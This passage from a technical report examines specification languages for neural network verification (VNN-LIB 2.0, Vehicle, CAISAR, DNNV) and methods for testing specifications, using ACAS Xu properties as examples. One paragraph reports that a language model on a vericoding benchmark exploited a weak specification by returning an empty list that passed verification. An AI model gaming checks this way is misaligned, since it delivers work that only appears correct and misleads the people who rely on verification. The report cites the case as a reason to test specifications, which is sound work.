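The declaration specifies that the network takes five numbers and returns five, all of type `real`. In version 1.0, the author could not specify whether a query was about exact arithmetic or the rounded arithmetic that computers use. With a type such as `float32`, the query is about rounded arithmetic. With `real`, as Roy and colleagues explain, the author explicitly allows the verifier to assume exact arithmetic and accepts that the result may be unsound. They did not want to declare all the existing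 verifiers that work this way non-compliant. The two kinds of arithmetic still differ as much as before, but an assessor can now see from the file which kind a proof is about.

Version 2.0 also has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each query means. ONNX has no formal semantics yet, so Roy and colleagues list what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They also wrote the standard in Agda, a proof assistant that checks whether definitions fit together. The printed paper shows why this check is useful, because its typing rule for `isomorphic-to`, the keyword for a network with the same structure as another but different weights, appears to end with a different keyword, `equal-to`.

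The Agda version covers the standard itself. Roy and colleagues offer it as a basis for future proofs about compilers and verifiers, but they do not report a proof about the standard's C++ parser and type checker.

The semantics define when a query is satisfiable, but a query still has no field for whether its assertions describe violations or good behavior. That depends on a convention outside the file, such as VNN-COMP's rules. If an author forgets to negate the desired property, the result is still a valid version 2.0 query, but it describes good behavior where it should describe violations.

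### What the type checker accepts

The table applies the typing rules to possible mistakes in property 1.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| `Y[5]`, a sixth output | rejected, index out of range |
| `X[0]` for an input of shape [1, 5] | rejected, one index for two dimensions |
| a `float32` value compared with a `float64` value | rejected, mixed number types |
| a HorizontalCAS network, which has three inputs | rejected, wrong shape |
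| ownship speed at least 0.5 and at most 0.45 | accepted |
| distance in feet for a network that expects normalized values | accepted |
| `<` in place of `>` in the last line | accepted |
| `Y[1]` in place of `Y[0]` | accepted |
| network 5_4 in place of 4_5 | accepted |

The rules check types and shapes. They never compare two constants, and a comparison has the same type whether it uses `<=` or `>=`. A comparison must include at least one variable, because variables supply the number type, and this requirement happens to exclude a few contradictions, such as `(<= 1.0 0.0)`. But contradictory preconditions usually consist of two assertions about the same variable, each valid by itself.

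Version 2.0 also lets a network have several inputs, which makes a new mistake possible. Suppose a network compares two camera images of the same size, and the author names them `earlier` and `later`. The verifier matches declared inputs to the inputs in the ONNX file by order and ignores their names. If the ONNX file has the earlier image first but the author declares `later` first, every assertion about `later` constrains the earlier image. The names would make the query look right to a reader. In Roy and colleagues' own example, the inputs are an image and a list of ten numbers, and swapping them would cause an error because their shapes differ.

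Ignoring the names was deliberate, because the names inside an ONNX file can change whenever somebody exports the network again, and matching by name would then break queries that were still correct. For the same reason, a query doesn't identify a particular ONNX file. Whoever starts the verifier connects the declared network to a file, and can use any file with the right types and shapes, including either of the two circulating versions of the ACAS Xu networks.

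The richer format could make some hidden requirements visible to reviewers. Version 2.0's grammar allows sums and products of inputs and outputs, so the proposers of the LinearizeNN benchmark could now state their requirement in the query instead of adding layers to the network. The power-grid benchmark would still need its extra component because the grammar has no sines or cosines. Version 2.0 can also describe several copies of one network. Authors previously had to merge the copies into a single ONNX file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed.

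VNN-COMP adopted version 2.0 of the format quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition had specifications in both the old version and version 2.0, and four of the six in the extended track had only version 2.0. Those four contain 200 of the 3,618 instances. Tools that didn't recognize a construct fell back to version 1.0 if it was available. The organizers want to use only version 2.0 next year, which would remove the small risk that two versions of a query differ and could lead two correct tools to answer different questions.

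### Vehicle solves for the author's variables

A well-typed VNN-LIB query still consists of constraints on the numbers that enter and leave the network. In Vehicle, the author can write about feet and feet per second. Property 1 could look like this:

```
property1 = forall x .
  validInput x and distantAndSlow x =>
    cocScore (acasXu (normalise x)) <= 1500
```

The author defines the named parts elsewhere in the file. `distantAndSlow` would contain the three limits from the requirement, `normalise` would contain the means and ranges of the inputs, and `cocScore` would convert the clear-of-conflict output back to its real scale.

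The compiler has to turn this into constraints on the network's own inputs and outputs, because VNN-LIB has no other variables. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, explain the difficulty with a small example. Are there two positive numbers a0 and a1 for which f([a0 + a1, a0 − a1]) is also positive? The network never receives a0 or a1. It receives x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1, so the compiler solves these equations for the author's variables:

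a0 = (x0 + x1)/2 and a1 = (x0 − x1)/2

It then replaces a0 and a1 wherever they occur. With y as the network's output, the query becomes

(x0 + x1)/2 > 0, (x0 − x1)/2 > 0 and y > 0

A person doing this by hand might reason that two positive numbers have a positive sum, and write only x0 > 0. That condition also admits x0 = 1 and x1 = 3, which stand for a0 = 2 and a1 = −1, so the query would cover inputs the person meant to exclude. Normalization is an easier case of the same problem, with one simple equation for each input.

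### From one requirement to two queries

A second example shows conversion and negation together. In their paper on the Vehicle language, Daggitt and colleagues verify a network that keeps a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 meters of the center, the requirement is

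−1.25 < output + 2 × current − previous < 1.25

Normalization adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8. Vehicle compiles the requirement into two queries. Both limit the normalized readings x0 and x1 to between 0.09375 and 0.90625, which stand for −3.25 and 3.25 meters. Each query then has one constraint on the output y:

| Violation | Constraint in the query |
|---|---|
| the sum is −1.25 or less | 16x0 − 8x1 + y ≤ 2.75 |
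| the sum is 1.25 or more | −16x0 + 8x1 − y ≤ −5.25 |

A reader can check the first constraint by hand. The current reading is 8x0 − 4 and the previous one is 8x1 − 4, so the sum in the requirement equals y + 16x0 − 8x1 − 4. This sum is at most −1.25 exactly when 16x0 − 8x1 + y is at most 2.75.

Few readers would recognize the original requirement in these numbers. An author writing them by hand would have to convert the bounds, reverse both comparisons and remember that either violation alone breaks the requirement. If the author put both constraints in one query, the sum would have to be at most −1.25 and at least 1.25 at once, which is impossible, so even a car that left the road would pass.

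Vehicle avoids this mistake by following fixed rules. To compile a "for all" statement, it negates the statement and moves the negation inward to the comparisons, swapping "and" and "or". It splits the result into queries where necessary and records how to combine their answers. Here the property holds only if both queries are unsat. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to meters.

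Compilation is also fast. Daggitt and colleagues compiled a specification of all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in an average of 0.47 seconds, excluding type checking. For robustness specifications with between 100 and 6,000 inputs, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs. This speed removes one practical reason for writing queries by hand, though it doesn't show that the compiled queries were correct.

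One of the language's two main limits is that a specification can't put "there exists" inside "for all", or the reverse. An author could not require, for example, that for every position of the intruder there is some ownship speed at which the network advises no turn. Verifiers search for one input that meets a list of constraints, and this requirement would need a separate search for every position.

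The compiler must also work backwards from the network's inputs to the author's variables. If it can only solve linear equations, it can handle normalization but not an input that the author squares first. These limits restrict what an author can express, but they don't cause false proofs, because the compiler stops with an error in both cases.

### CAISAR moves the conversion into the network

CAISAR leaves the limits in feet and changes the network instead. For property 1, Alberti and colleagues give a specification that normalizes the five inputs, runs the network, converts the clear-of-conflict score back to its original scale and requires the result to be at most 1,500. CAISAR adds these conversions to the network's graph and writes a new ONNX file. The edited network accepts distances in feet and returns scores on their original scale, so the query can use the same numbers as the requirement.

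This approach doesn't need to work backwards, because the new steps calculate in the same direction as the network. But the resulting network is unusual. CAISAR picks out each input separately, converts it and joins the results again, whereas verifiers work best on large blocks of numbers.

Alberti and colleagues measured the overhead with four tools. They ran each of the ten ACAS Xu properties on one network, first with the original normalized query and then with the version in real units.

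| Tool | Original queries | Queries in real units |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 6 proved, 1 violated, 2 timeouts, 1 crash | 10 failures |
| maraboupy | 6 proved, 2 violated, 2 timeouts | 4 violated, 6 timeouts |
| PyRAT | 6 proved, 4 timeouts | 2 proved, 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 8 proved, 2 violated | 6 proved, 1 violated, 3 crashes |

Marabou failed on every edited network because it doesn't support the operation that joins the converted inputs. PyRAT supports it but took much longer. It proved property 10 in 13 seconds from the original query but timed out on the version in real units. nnenum slowed down only slightly when it didn't crash, and Alberti and colleagues attribute the crashes to a known bug in how it reads ONNX files.

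More worryingly, maraboupy, a Python interface to Marabou, reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9 when they were written in real units, although the original specification has none. It also reported a counterexample to the original version of property 10, which Marabou itself had proved. Maraboupy warned about a loss of numerical precision while checking that property, which Alberti and colleagues suggest may explain the contradiction. Running these false counterexamples through the network should reveal that they are wrong, but they show that a clearer specification can expose a verifier to networks its developers seldom tested.

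Alberti and colleagues write that editing the graph preserved PyRAT's outcome for every property. PyRAT finished both versions of only two properties, so this is true only in the sense that no answers conflicted. nnenum gives better evidence, since it returned the same verdict for both versions of seven properties. But matching verdicts are only weak evidence that two versions mean the same thing, as the unconverted threshold for property 1 showed.

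Vehicle leaves the network file unchanged, but hardly anyone will want to read its queries, which use normalized values like those an expert would write. CAISAR's query keeps the numbers from the requirement, but the verifier checks an edited network instead of the file in the aircraft. An assessor who accepts the proof therefore has to trust that the edited network equals the original one plus the right conversions.

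CAISAR specifications can include normalization and use more than one network, as Alberti and colleagues' newer examples show. Daggitt and colleagues say that specifications in CAISAR and DNNV can't generally include normalization and can use only a single network, but they cite a description from 2022, and their criticism is now out of date, at least for CAISAR.

### DNNV converts the bounds

DNNV's property language is a form of Python. In its version of property 3, the author lists the limits in feet and radians, and ordinary Python code subtracts the means and divides by the ranges. The property then requires that `argmin(N(x))`, the position of the lowest score, is not 0. The author states what the network must do, without negating it. The word `argmin` also makes it easier to notice if somebody reuses the property for a system that picks the highest score.

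However, only the bounds are written in real units. The variable `x` in the property is still the normalized input, which matters when a condition relates two inputs. Suppose the author wants the intruder to be slower than the ownship and writes `x[0,4] < x[0,3]`. An intruder at 640 feet per second is slower than an ownship at 660, but their normalized speeds are 0.033 and 0.009 respectively, so the condition would exclude this encounter. In Vehicle, the author could compare the real speeds directly.

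### Mistakes that still compile

Daggitt and colleagues describe Vehicle as the first tool that aims to bridge the embedding gap. It automates the conversion from real units to network values, but the specification writer must define how the two are related. If that definition is wrong, the compiler applies the wrong conversion.

The normalization function in the ACAS Xu example from Vehicle's tutorial divides by the difference between two lists, called maximum input values and minimum input values. An author reusing it could easily fill these lists with the physical limits of each input, which would look natural in the code but give the wrong range for distance. Even with the correct mean, property 1 would then cover distances from 55,651 to 60,424 feet, a small error that would leave the last 336 feet of the intended region unchecked.

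The tutorial's wrapper around the network converts the inputs but not the outputs. This is enough for properties that compare scores with each other. Property 1 compares a score with a threshold, so the specification's author also has to convert one or the other. If the network's scores are rescaled, Vehicle would still accept the unconverted `<= 1500`.

An author can also forget to call the normalization function. In the tutorial, this function turns an `UnnormalisedInput` into an `Input`, but the keyword for defining a type only creates another name for an existing one, as Daggitt and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their paper on the language. If both names stand for a list of five real numbers, the compiler should accept either in place of the other and so miss the mistake. The car example by Daggitt and colleagues uses the same type name for raw and normalized readings.

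Names for positions work similarly. The car specification defines `currentPosition` as 0 and `previousPosition` as 1, and the requirement uses these names throughout. A reviewer therefore has to check the numbers only where they are defined, whereas in VNN-LIB they could be confused separately in each line. But if the author had swapped the two numbers in the definitions, every later line would still look correct while referring to the wrong sensor reading.

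High-level languages also make a few new mistakes possible. If an author writes "exists" where the requirement needs "for all", one distant encounter with an acceptable score is enough to make property 1 true, which could lead to a false proof. If the author joins the precondition and postcondition with "and" instead of an implication, any encounter outside the intended region violates the property, which produces an obvious false alarm.

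Finally, a specification may not contain every value it depends on. Vehicle lets the author declare a parameter, such as the radius ε of a robustness property, and supply its value when running the compiler. DNNV's example robustness property similarly uses an ε of 1 unless the user supplies another value. Whether 1 is a sensible radius depends on the pixel scale. To tell which property was verified, a reviewer therefore needs the command that started the run as well as the specification.

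### Could types catch wrong units?

None of these languages distinguishes a distance in feet from a distance in meters. The *Tensors* page of Vehicle's language manual defines a type by its kind of data and its dimensions, so `Tensor Real [24, 24]` is a 24-by-24 grid of real numbers. The contents list in Vehicle's *Specification language* has a chapter on alternative names for types but none on units. The types in CAISAR's published grammar don't include units either.

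Types can carry units, and the general-purpose language F# has supported this for years. The programmer marks a number as feet, and the compiler works out the units of every result. It allows feet minus feet, rejects feet minus meters, and treats feet divided by feet as a plain number. If a distance, its mean and its range are all in feet, the normalized distance has no unit, and the network could accept only values without units.

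Applied to the five slips in converting property 1's distances, these checks would have a mixed record:

| Slip | Would unit types catch it? |
|---|---|
| bounds left in feet for a normalized network | yes |
| bounds in meters, converted as if they were feet | yes, if the author marks them as meters |
| normalized bounds for a network that takes feet | yes |
| mean not subtracted | no, because feet divided by feet still gives a plain number |
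| constants guessed from the input's limits | no, because the wrong constants are also in feet |

A range check would catch the missing mean, but neither method would catch the guessed constants. A simple system of unit types might treat angles as plain numbers, because degrees and radians are both ratios, so angles would need special treatment. The scores would too, because they have no physical unit. The author would have to invent a unit for the original scale to prevent 1,500 from being used in place of 3.9911.

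A simpler way to catch some of the same errors would be for the language to treat raw and normalized inputs as different types, rather than as two names for one type. The compiler would then reject a specification that left out normalization or applied it twice, though it would still accept one that normalized with the wrong mean.

Neither stricter formats nor high-level languages would compare the specification with the deployed system. The aircraft's software has its own normalization code, so the means and ranges in a Vehicle or CAISAR file are a second copy. If an engineer retrains the network with new constants and updates only one copy, both programs still compile despite the mismatch.

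### The compiler needs checking too

An author who uses a high-level language makes fewer conversions by hand but depends on more software. CAISAR's connection to Marabou once left out the negation, and such a mistake affects every property that passes through the faulty code. It may also go unnoticed for longer than a mistake in a handwritten query, because users of Vehicle don't normally see the queries it generates.

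A mathematical proof that the compiler preserves meaning would largely remove this concern. Vehicle's developers (Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) report an Agda proof that the compiler's translation into verifier queries is sound. They proved the same for its translation into a training objective, but not for its export to theorem provers.

According to Vehicle's public code repository, however, the proof covers only a "core subset" of the language, and quantifiers are among the features still missing. Unless that description is out of date, the proof doesn't cover "for all", the quantifier that every property in this field needs. The earlier version of the paper also states that the proofs use exact fractions, not floating-point numbers.

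Daggitt and colleagues argue in prose that their full compilation method preserves a specification's meaning. Almost every step rewrites one small part of the specification, so a reader can check each step separately. The exception is the step that adds equations for the network's inputs, but those equations only constrain variables that the compiler has just created. The equation solver does all the arithmetic, so the result is numerically sound if the solver is. The argument is plausible, but they leave a formal proof to future work. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes such a proof possible because it defines the meaning of the target language, which a proof that the translation preserves meaning requires. For CAISAR's graph editing, Alberti and colleagues report experiments but no proof.

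Vehicle guards against changes after verification by storing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for every network and dataset it used. If somebody retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the proof in Agda fails. The check doesn't detect whether the author chose the right network.

The table compares the four languages, assuming their software works correctly. "Possible" means that an author can still make the mistake and the sources describe no error message for it.

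| Mistake | VNN-LIB 2.0 | Vehicle | CAISAR | DNNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index out of range | rejected | rejected | unclear | unclear |
| Slip in converting a bound by hand | possible | avoided | avoided | avoided for simple bounds |
| Normalization left out | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Wrong mean or range, or meters for feet | possible | possible, but in one place | possible, but in one place | possible, but in one place |
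| Missing negation, or "and" for "or" between violations | possible | avoided | avoided | avoided |
| Lowest and highest score confused | possible | possible | possible | possible, but `argmin` makes it easier to see |
| Wrong input or output, within range | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Precondition that no input meets | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Wrong network of the right shape | possible | possible, but later changes break the proof in Agda | possible | possible |

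## How can a specification be tested before its proof is trusted?

All four languages in the table above still accept a wrong mean, a wrong output index and a precondition that no input meets. Programmers find comparable mistakes in ordinary code by running it on cases whose answers they already know. Reviewers can test a specification the same way, because it determines whether an input is covered and whether an output is acceptable.

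### Ten faults in verified software

The best evidence that such tests find real faults comes from conventional software. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In one example, a sorting method's postcondition requires only that the output be in ascending order. An empty list meets that requirement, so a method that always returns one passes. The postcondition should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

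IronSpec combines three methods:

| Method | How it works | Faults it led to in real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity checker | flags inputs and outputs that the postcondition never mentions | 5 |
| Spec-testing proofs | the tester picks one case and asks Dafny to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it | 3 |
| Mutation | a program makes the specification slightly stricter and checks whether the old proof still passes | 2 |

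Goldweber and colleagues applied these methods to 14 specifications, eight of them small examples with planted faults and six from real verified systems. They found ten faults in the six real specifications, at least one in each, and the systems' developers confirmed them. In Amazon's encryption library, for example, the specification would have accepted an encryption method that returned a single zero byte for every message. The library's code appeared to be correct, but the proof didn't establish that.

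Three of the faults were in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers in a blockchain network agree even if some of them are malicious. Its specification describes what a malicious computer can do, and part of that description wrongly ruled out some attacks. Two other parts of the specification were too loose. The safety proof passed only because these faults offset each other, and it failed when the researchers removed the incorrect restriction on attacks.

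Mutation also produced false alarms. Of the 61 stricter specifications that still passed, the researchers judged 13 harmless. All 13 were among the 25 that came from real systems, so about half of the warnings there were false. Investigating a warning took between tens of minutes and a few hours.

No published study appears to have applied these methods to neural network properties. Most of the methods carry over, and some become easier, because a query contains little except numbers and comparisons. The sanity checker is an exception because it would warn about Property 1, which deliberately limits only one of five scores, even when the property is correct.

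### Inputs and outputs with known answers

To test a precondition, the tester chooses encounters from the English requirement and writes them in feet and feet per second. The deployed preprocessing code then converts them, and the tester checks whether the results satisfy the query's input lines. For property 1, four encounters could look like this, with both angles set to zero:

| Distance | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Covered? | Normalized values to check |
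|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58,000 ft | 1,180 ft/s | 30 ft/s | yes | 0.634, 0.482 and −0.475 |
| 50,000 ft | 1,180 ft/s | 30 ft/s | no | distance 0.501, below 0.6 |
| 58,000 ft | 1,100 ft/s | 30 ft/s | no | ownship speed 0.409, below 0.45 |
| 58,000 ft | 1,180 ft/s | 100 ft/s | no | intruder speed −0.417, above −0.45 |

Each of the last three encounters breaks exactly one limit. If an encounter broke two, the query could omit one of those limits and still reject the encounter. Encounters close to a limit make the test more precise. If the query correctly covers an encounter at 55,950 feet and excludes one at 55,940 feet, its distance limit is wrong by at most ten feet.

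A single test of this kind would have exposed a mistake in published work on neural networks. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, needed a condition that forces a number between 0 and 1 to be one of the two. An earlier proof had used this one, in which ε is a very small number:

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

The condition was supposed to admit only values of x within ε of 0 or 1, but it is true for every x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, for example, both terms on the left are zero, so the condition holds. Testing 0.5 as a value that should be rejected would have revealed the error. Manino and colleagues replaced the condition with x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0, which is true only at 0 and 1.

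Testing a postcondition takes lists of scores instead of encounters. Two are enough for property 1:

| Clear of conflict | Each of the other four | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | yes |
| 1,400 | 1,600 | no |

The query describes violations, so the first list of scores must satisfy its last line and the second must not. After normalization, the clear-of-conflict score is 4.259 in the first list and 3.724 in the second, on either side of the limit of 3.991. The other four scores in each list are on the opposite side of the limit from clear of conflict, because if all five were equal, a query that limited the wrong score would pass. The aircraft's software only needs to compare scores with each other, so it may contain no code for converting them. The tester would then have to take the conversion from the training code.

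Tests of a specification should include wrong answers as well as right ones. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a collection of tasks in which language models write verified programs. One task is to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification requires that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the original list and occurs once in the result. The right answer satisfies this, but so does an empty list, because no number is in an empty list or occurs once in it, and both sides of "exactly when" are therefore always false. A language model found this gap and returned an empty list. Testing the specification with only the right answer would not have revealed the gap.

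Writing wrong answers by hand is tedious, so *SpecRL* (2026) describes a way to automate it. A language model proposes plausible wrong outputs, such as results that are off by one, and the method scores a specification by the share of these outputs it rejects.

Testing a specification can be quick. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports tests on two published collections of Lean specifications. The tests checked that known inputs met the precondition, known outputs met the postcondition, and randomly chosen or altered outputs failed the postcondition. In one collection, nine minutes of testing found faults in 13 of 189 specifications. In the other, which had 161 specifications, the tests found 18 problems, at least one of which was in a program rather than a specification.

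Random wrong outputs worked well there because most of the problems have a single right answer. But a network property usually permits a wide range of outputs, so a random change to an acceptable score may well give another acceptable score. The tester therefore has to choose wrong outputs deliberately.

### Networks with known behavior

The reviewer can also run the verifier on the unchanged query with the real network replaced by one whose behavior is obvious. The simplest choice is a network that ignores its input. If it always gives clear of conflict a score of 2,000 and every other advisory 0, it violates property 1 everywhere, so the verifier must return sat. If it instead gives clear of conflict 0 and every other advisory 2,000, the verifier must return unsat.

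A network with constant outputs can't show whether the query covers the right region, because it fails in every region. For that, the reviewer needs a network that fails in only part of the intended one. With x0 as the normalized distance, this formula gives a suitable clear-of-conflict score:

y0 = 200 × (max(0, x0 − 0.6) − 2 × max(0, x0 − 0.64) + max(0, x0 − 0.68))

The score is zero up to x0 = 0.6, rises to 8 at 0.64, then returns to zero at 0.68 and stays there. In real units, the peak is about 3,000, for an intruder 58,358 feet away. The correct query must therefore return sat. A query that wrongly sets the distances to billions of feet returns unsat, because the network satisfies the property at those distances.

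Training can also produce networks with known failures. *SoundnessBench* (2024), the test for verifier bugs mentioned earlier, created its 206 counterexamples by training networks to be wrong on chosen inputs and right on most others. A reviewer testing a specification doesn't need to make the failures hard to find.

Manino and colleagues built problems with known answers in several other ways for NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 small neural network programs in C. The property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. For functions with a single input, they tried every 32-bit number. Other networks have a structure that determines the answer, and a known counterexample proves that some properties fail. Trying every input is infeasible for ACAS Xu, because its five 32-bit inputs have about 10⁴⁸ combinations.

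The benchmark is meant for testing verifiers, and the eight that Manino and colleagues tried gave wrong verdicts on 3% of the problems on average. An unexpected verdict on a test network can therefore come from an error in either the query or the verifier. For a network as simple as the two above, the reviewer can work out the correct verdict for the query by hand. If the verifier gave that verdict, the error is in the query.

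Real failures are also good test cases. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to real software, required each specification to reject the unrepaired program, and reports that the specifications rejected all 1,709 faulty versions. A team that verifies networks may have similar test cases, such as an earlier network that gave dangerous advice in simulation.

When there are no real failures to test a specification against, a program can generate some. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) made small changes to 794 Dafny programs and left the specifications unchanged. They examined 284 altered programs that still passed verification and found five specifications that were too weak. Many altered programs pass simply because the change doesn't affect what the program does. For a network, comparable changes would be swapping two outputs or reversing the sign of the last layer.

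*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that others can check that a specification is weak, meaning that two programs can both satisfy it and give different outputs for the same input. In one example, the program should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but the specification only requires the answer to be at least zero. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a replacement that always returns 0 also satisfies the specification. Of the specifications labelled "strong" in one part of a published benchmark, 70.2% were weak.

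That definition would be too strict for network properties, since property 1 is supposed to allow many different networks. A second network that passes reveals a flaw in the specification only if it also does something the requirement was meant to prevent.

### Changing a limit on purpose

A reviewer can also change a specification and check that the verdict is what a correct specification would give. Suppose a network always gives clear of conflict a score of 1,490 and the other advisories 0. It satisfies property 1, but if the reviewer lowers the limit from 1,500 to 1,480, the verdict must change from unsat to sat. If the query's threshold is in the wrong units, both versions return unsat, which reveals the mistake.

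NeuroCodeBench 2.0 contains a more elaborate version of this experiment. Manino and colleagues trained 16 networks to imitate a curve and measured each network's error at every 32-bit number between −2 and 3. They then chose a small interval around the input with the largest error, calculated the exact maximum error there, and wrote six properties that limit the error, with each limit twice the previous one. The first three limits are below the maximum, so those properties fail, and the last three are above it, so those hold. The verdict should therefore change exactly once along the series.

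Some expectations apply to every network, including the real one. For example, lowering the score limit or widening the region makes property 1 harder to satisfy, so neither change can turn a violation into a proof. If the author forgot the negation, lowering the limit can turn a violation into a proof, because the verifier then searches for scores below the limit and there are fewer to find.

A change tests only the part of the query that it affects. Lowering the score limit, for example, doesn't test the distances. To test those, the reviewer has to move a distance limit and use a network that fails just outside it.

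When a stricter version of a specification still passes, IronSpec treats that as a warning. The warning is less useful for numerical limits because, as the discussion of vacuity showed, they can often be made slightly stricter and still hold.

### Writing the query twice

Another method is to have a second person write the query from the English requirement and let a solver compare the two versions. Let V1 and V2 stand for the constraints in each query. The solver looks for any combination of inputs x and outputs y that meets

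(V1(x, y) and not V2(x, y)) or (V2(x, y) and not V1(x, y))

A solver can compare two queries for the same property without a network by searching for a combination of inputs and scores that satisfies one query but not the other. For property 1, there are just ten numbers to find, five inputs and five scores, and every constraint is a simple comparison. If no such combination exists, the two queries will give the same verdict for every network. Otherwise the solver returns a case on which they disagree, and the two authors can discuss it in feet and seconds. For the two published versions of property 4, it might return a case with an intruder flying at 750 feet per second, which only one version covers.

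A solver that compares two specifications can report trivial differences. One version of CAISAR's code uses a mean distance of 19,791 feet, while DNNV uses 19,791.091. The two differ by about an inch, and the solver will find an encounter that falls within that inch unless the reviewers tell it to ignore differences smaller than, say, one foot.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* gives an idea of what such a comparison can find. The researchers had a language model write 188 specifications from English descriptions, and then compared them with the versions that people had written for the same collection. They were logically equivalent in 150 cases. The other 38 were:

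| Reason for the difference | Number |
|---|---|
| Fault in the human version | 16 |
| Harmless difference in the precondition | 14 |
| Ambiguous description | 3 |
| Machine version stricter than necessary | 2 |
| Machine version wrong | 3 |

More than half of the differences therefore came from a fault on one side or the other, and most of those faults were in the versions that people had treated as the reference. The comparison took about eight hours, far longer than the nine minutes of tests, but it also found three faults that the tests had missed.

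Agreement between two versions of a specification means little if their writers shared work. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had pairs of language models formalize the numerical entry criteria of clinical trials, such as age limits. When both models received the same list of extracted facts, their versions agreed at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When two copies of the same model each worked from the original text, their versions agreed for only 59.3% of 91 documents. The versions contradicted each other for 26.4%, and for the rest, one omitted something the other included.

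The low figure doesn't mean that 40% of the formalizations were wrong, because Maji told one model to follow the text literally and the other to infer what the doctors intended, which encourages disagreement. The experiment also had no correct answers to compare with. In another pairing, the outputs matched because one model's code called the formula that the other had written, which was discovered only by inspecting the code.

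For property 1, independence means giving the second author the requirement in feet and the training or preprocessing code, but not the first author's normalized bounds or table of constants. Sending a single query to several verifiers, as CAISAR can, doesn't provide this independence.

### Replaying a counterexample through the deployed code

When a verifier returns sat, the reviewer can check the counterexample against the real system:

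1. Convert its inputs to real units with the constants that the query's author used.
2. Run the resulting encounter through the deployed preprocessing code, and check that the original normalized values come out.
3. Run the network and the rule that selects an advisory.
4. Compare the encounter and the advisory, or the score if the property limits one, with the English requirement.

The second step exposes wrong constants, including some that a range check would miss. In an earlier example, an author guessed a mean of 30,380 and a range of 60,760 for the distance. With those constants, a normalized distance of 0.45 stands for 57,722 feet, which looks right for property 1. But the deployed code turns 57,722 feet into 0.629, so the author's constants and the code's can't both be correct.

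The replay that Ladner and colleagues describe for VNN-COMP skips this step, because it starts from the input values in the query.

When the verifier returns unsat, it gives no input to replay. The reviewer can then delete the query's output lines, as in the vacuity check described earlier, run the verifier again, and replay the input it returns.

### Six planted faults

One way to compare the tests is to plant one fault at a time in the correct normalized query for property 1. Property 1 allows every angle, so the mistake with degrees has to be planted in property 3, where the intruder's angle must be within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. The last column assumes a network that satisfies the intended property.

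| Fault | Correct version | Faulty version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw threshold | Y0 > 3.9911 | Y0 > 1500 | unsat |
| Raw distance | X0 from 0.6 to 0.6799 | X0 from 55,947.691 to 60,760 | sat or unsat |
| Condition not negated | Y0 > 3.9911 | Y0 ≤ 3.9911 | sat |
| Swapped bounds | X3 ≥ 0.45 and ≤ 0.5 | X3 ≥ 0.5 and ≤ 0.45 | unsat |
| Wrong output | Y0 > 3.9911 | Y1 > 3.9911 | sat or unsat |
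| Degrees for radians | X1 within 0.00955 of zero | X1 within 0.000167 of zero | unsat |

Three of the six faults will always look like a successful proof. The next table shows which tests would catch each fault. Its entries follow from the definitions and arithmetic above, not from running a verifier.

| Fault | Known inputs | Known outputs | Constant bad network | Bad network that fails in part of the region | Changed limit | Second encoding | Replay |
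|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw threshold | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Raw distance | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | only after sat |
| Condition not negated | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Swapped bounds | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Wrong output | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | only after sat |
| Degrees for radians | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

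For property 3, the partly bad network prefers "clear of conflict" only when the intruder is between 0.02 and 0.06 radians off center. The reviewer then widens the angle limit from 0.06 to 0.10 radians, using a second network that fails only between 0.07 and 0.09 radians. In the other rows, the reviewer changes the score limit instead.

Known inputs and known outputs together catch all six faults without running a verifier, but the cases must be chosen carefully. For example, an encounter at 0.05 radians reveals the degrees mistake because the faulty query wrongly excludes it. Testing only an intruder exactly straight ahead would miss the mistake, because that angle is zero in any unit.

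Testing the specification on the partly bad network does not catch the missing negation. That network behaves well in the rest of the region, so the backwards query finds an acceptable score there and returns sat, the verdict the reviewer expects. Checking the counterexample would reveal the mistake, because its score is within the limit.

The column for the second encoding contains only "yes", but this assumes that the second author doesn't repeat the mistake. If a design document gives the limit as 1,500 without mentioning that the network's scores are rescaled, both authors may copy that number.

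The planted faults are also large, so the tests may look more effective than they would be in practice. If the distance limit were wrong by five feet, neither bad network would reveal the error, and the known inputs would reveal it only if one fell between the wrong limit and the correct one. A carefully written second encoding would still catch it.

### What tests cannot reveal

All these tests compare the query with someone's understanding of the requirement. If the requirement is mistaken, the expected answers will contain the same mistake. Property 2 is arguably such a case, because the networks' violations of it turned out to be acceptable. A tester who followed its wording would classify those outcomes as violations, just as the query does, so every test would pass.

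A tester can also copy a wrong number from the source used to write the query. If the test cases for property 4 come from that source, they will pass whichever of the two published speed ranges it gives.

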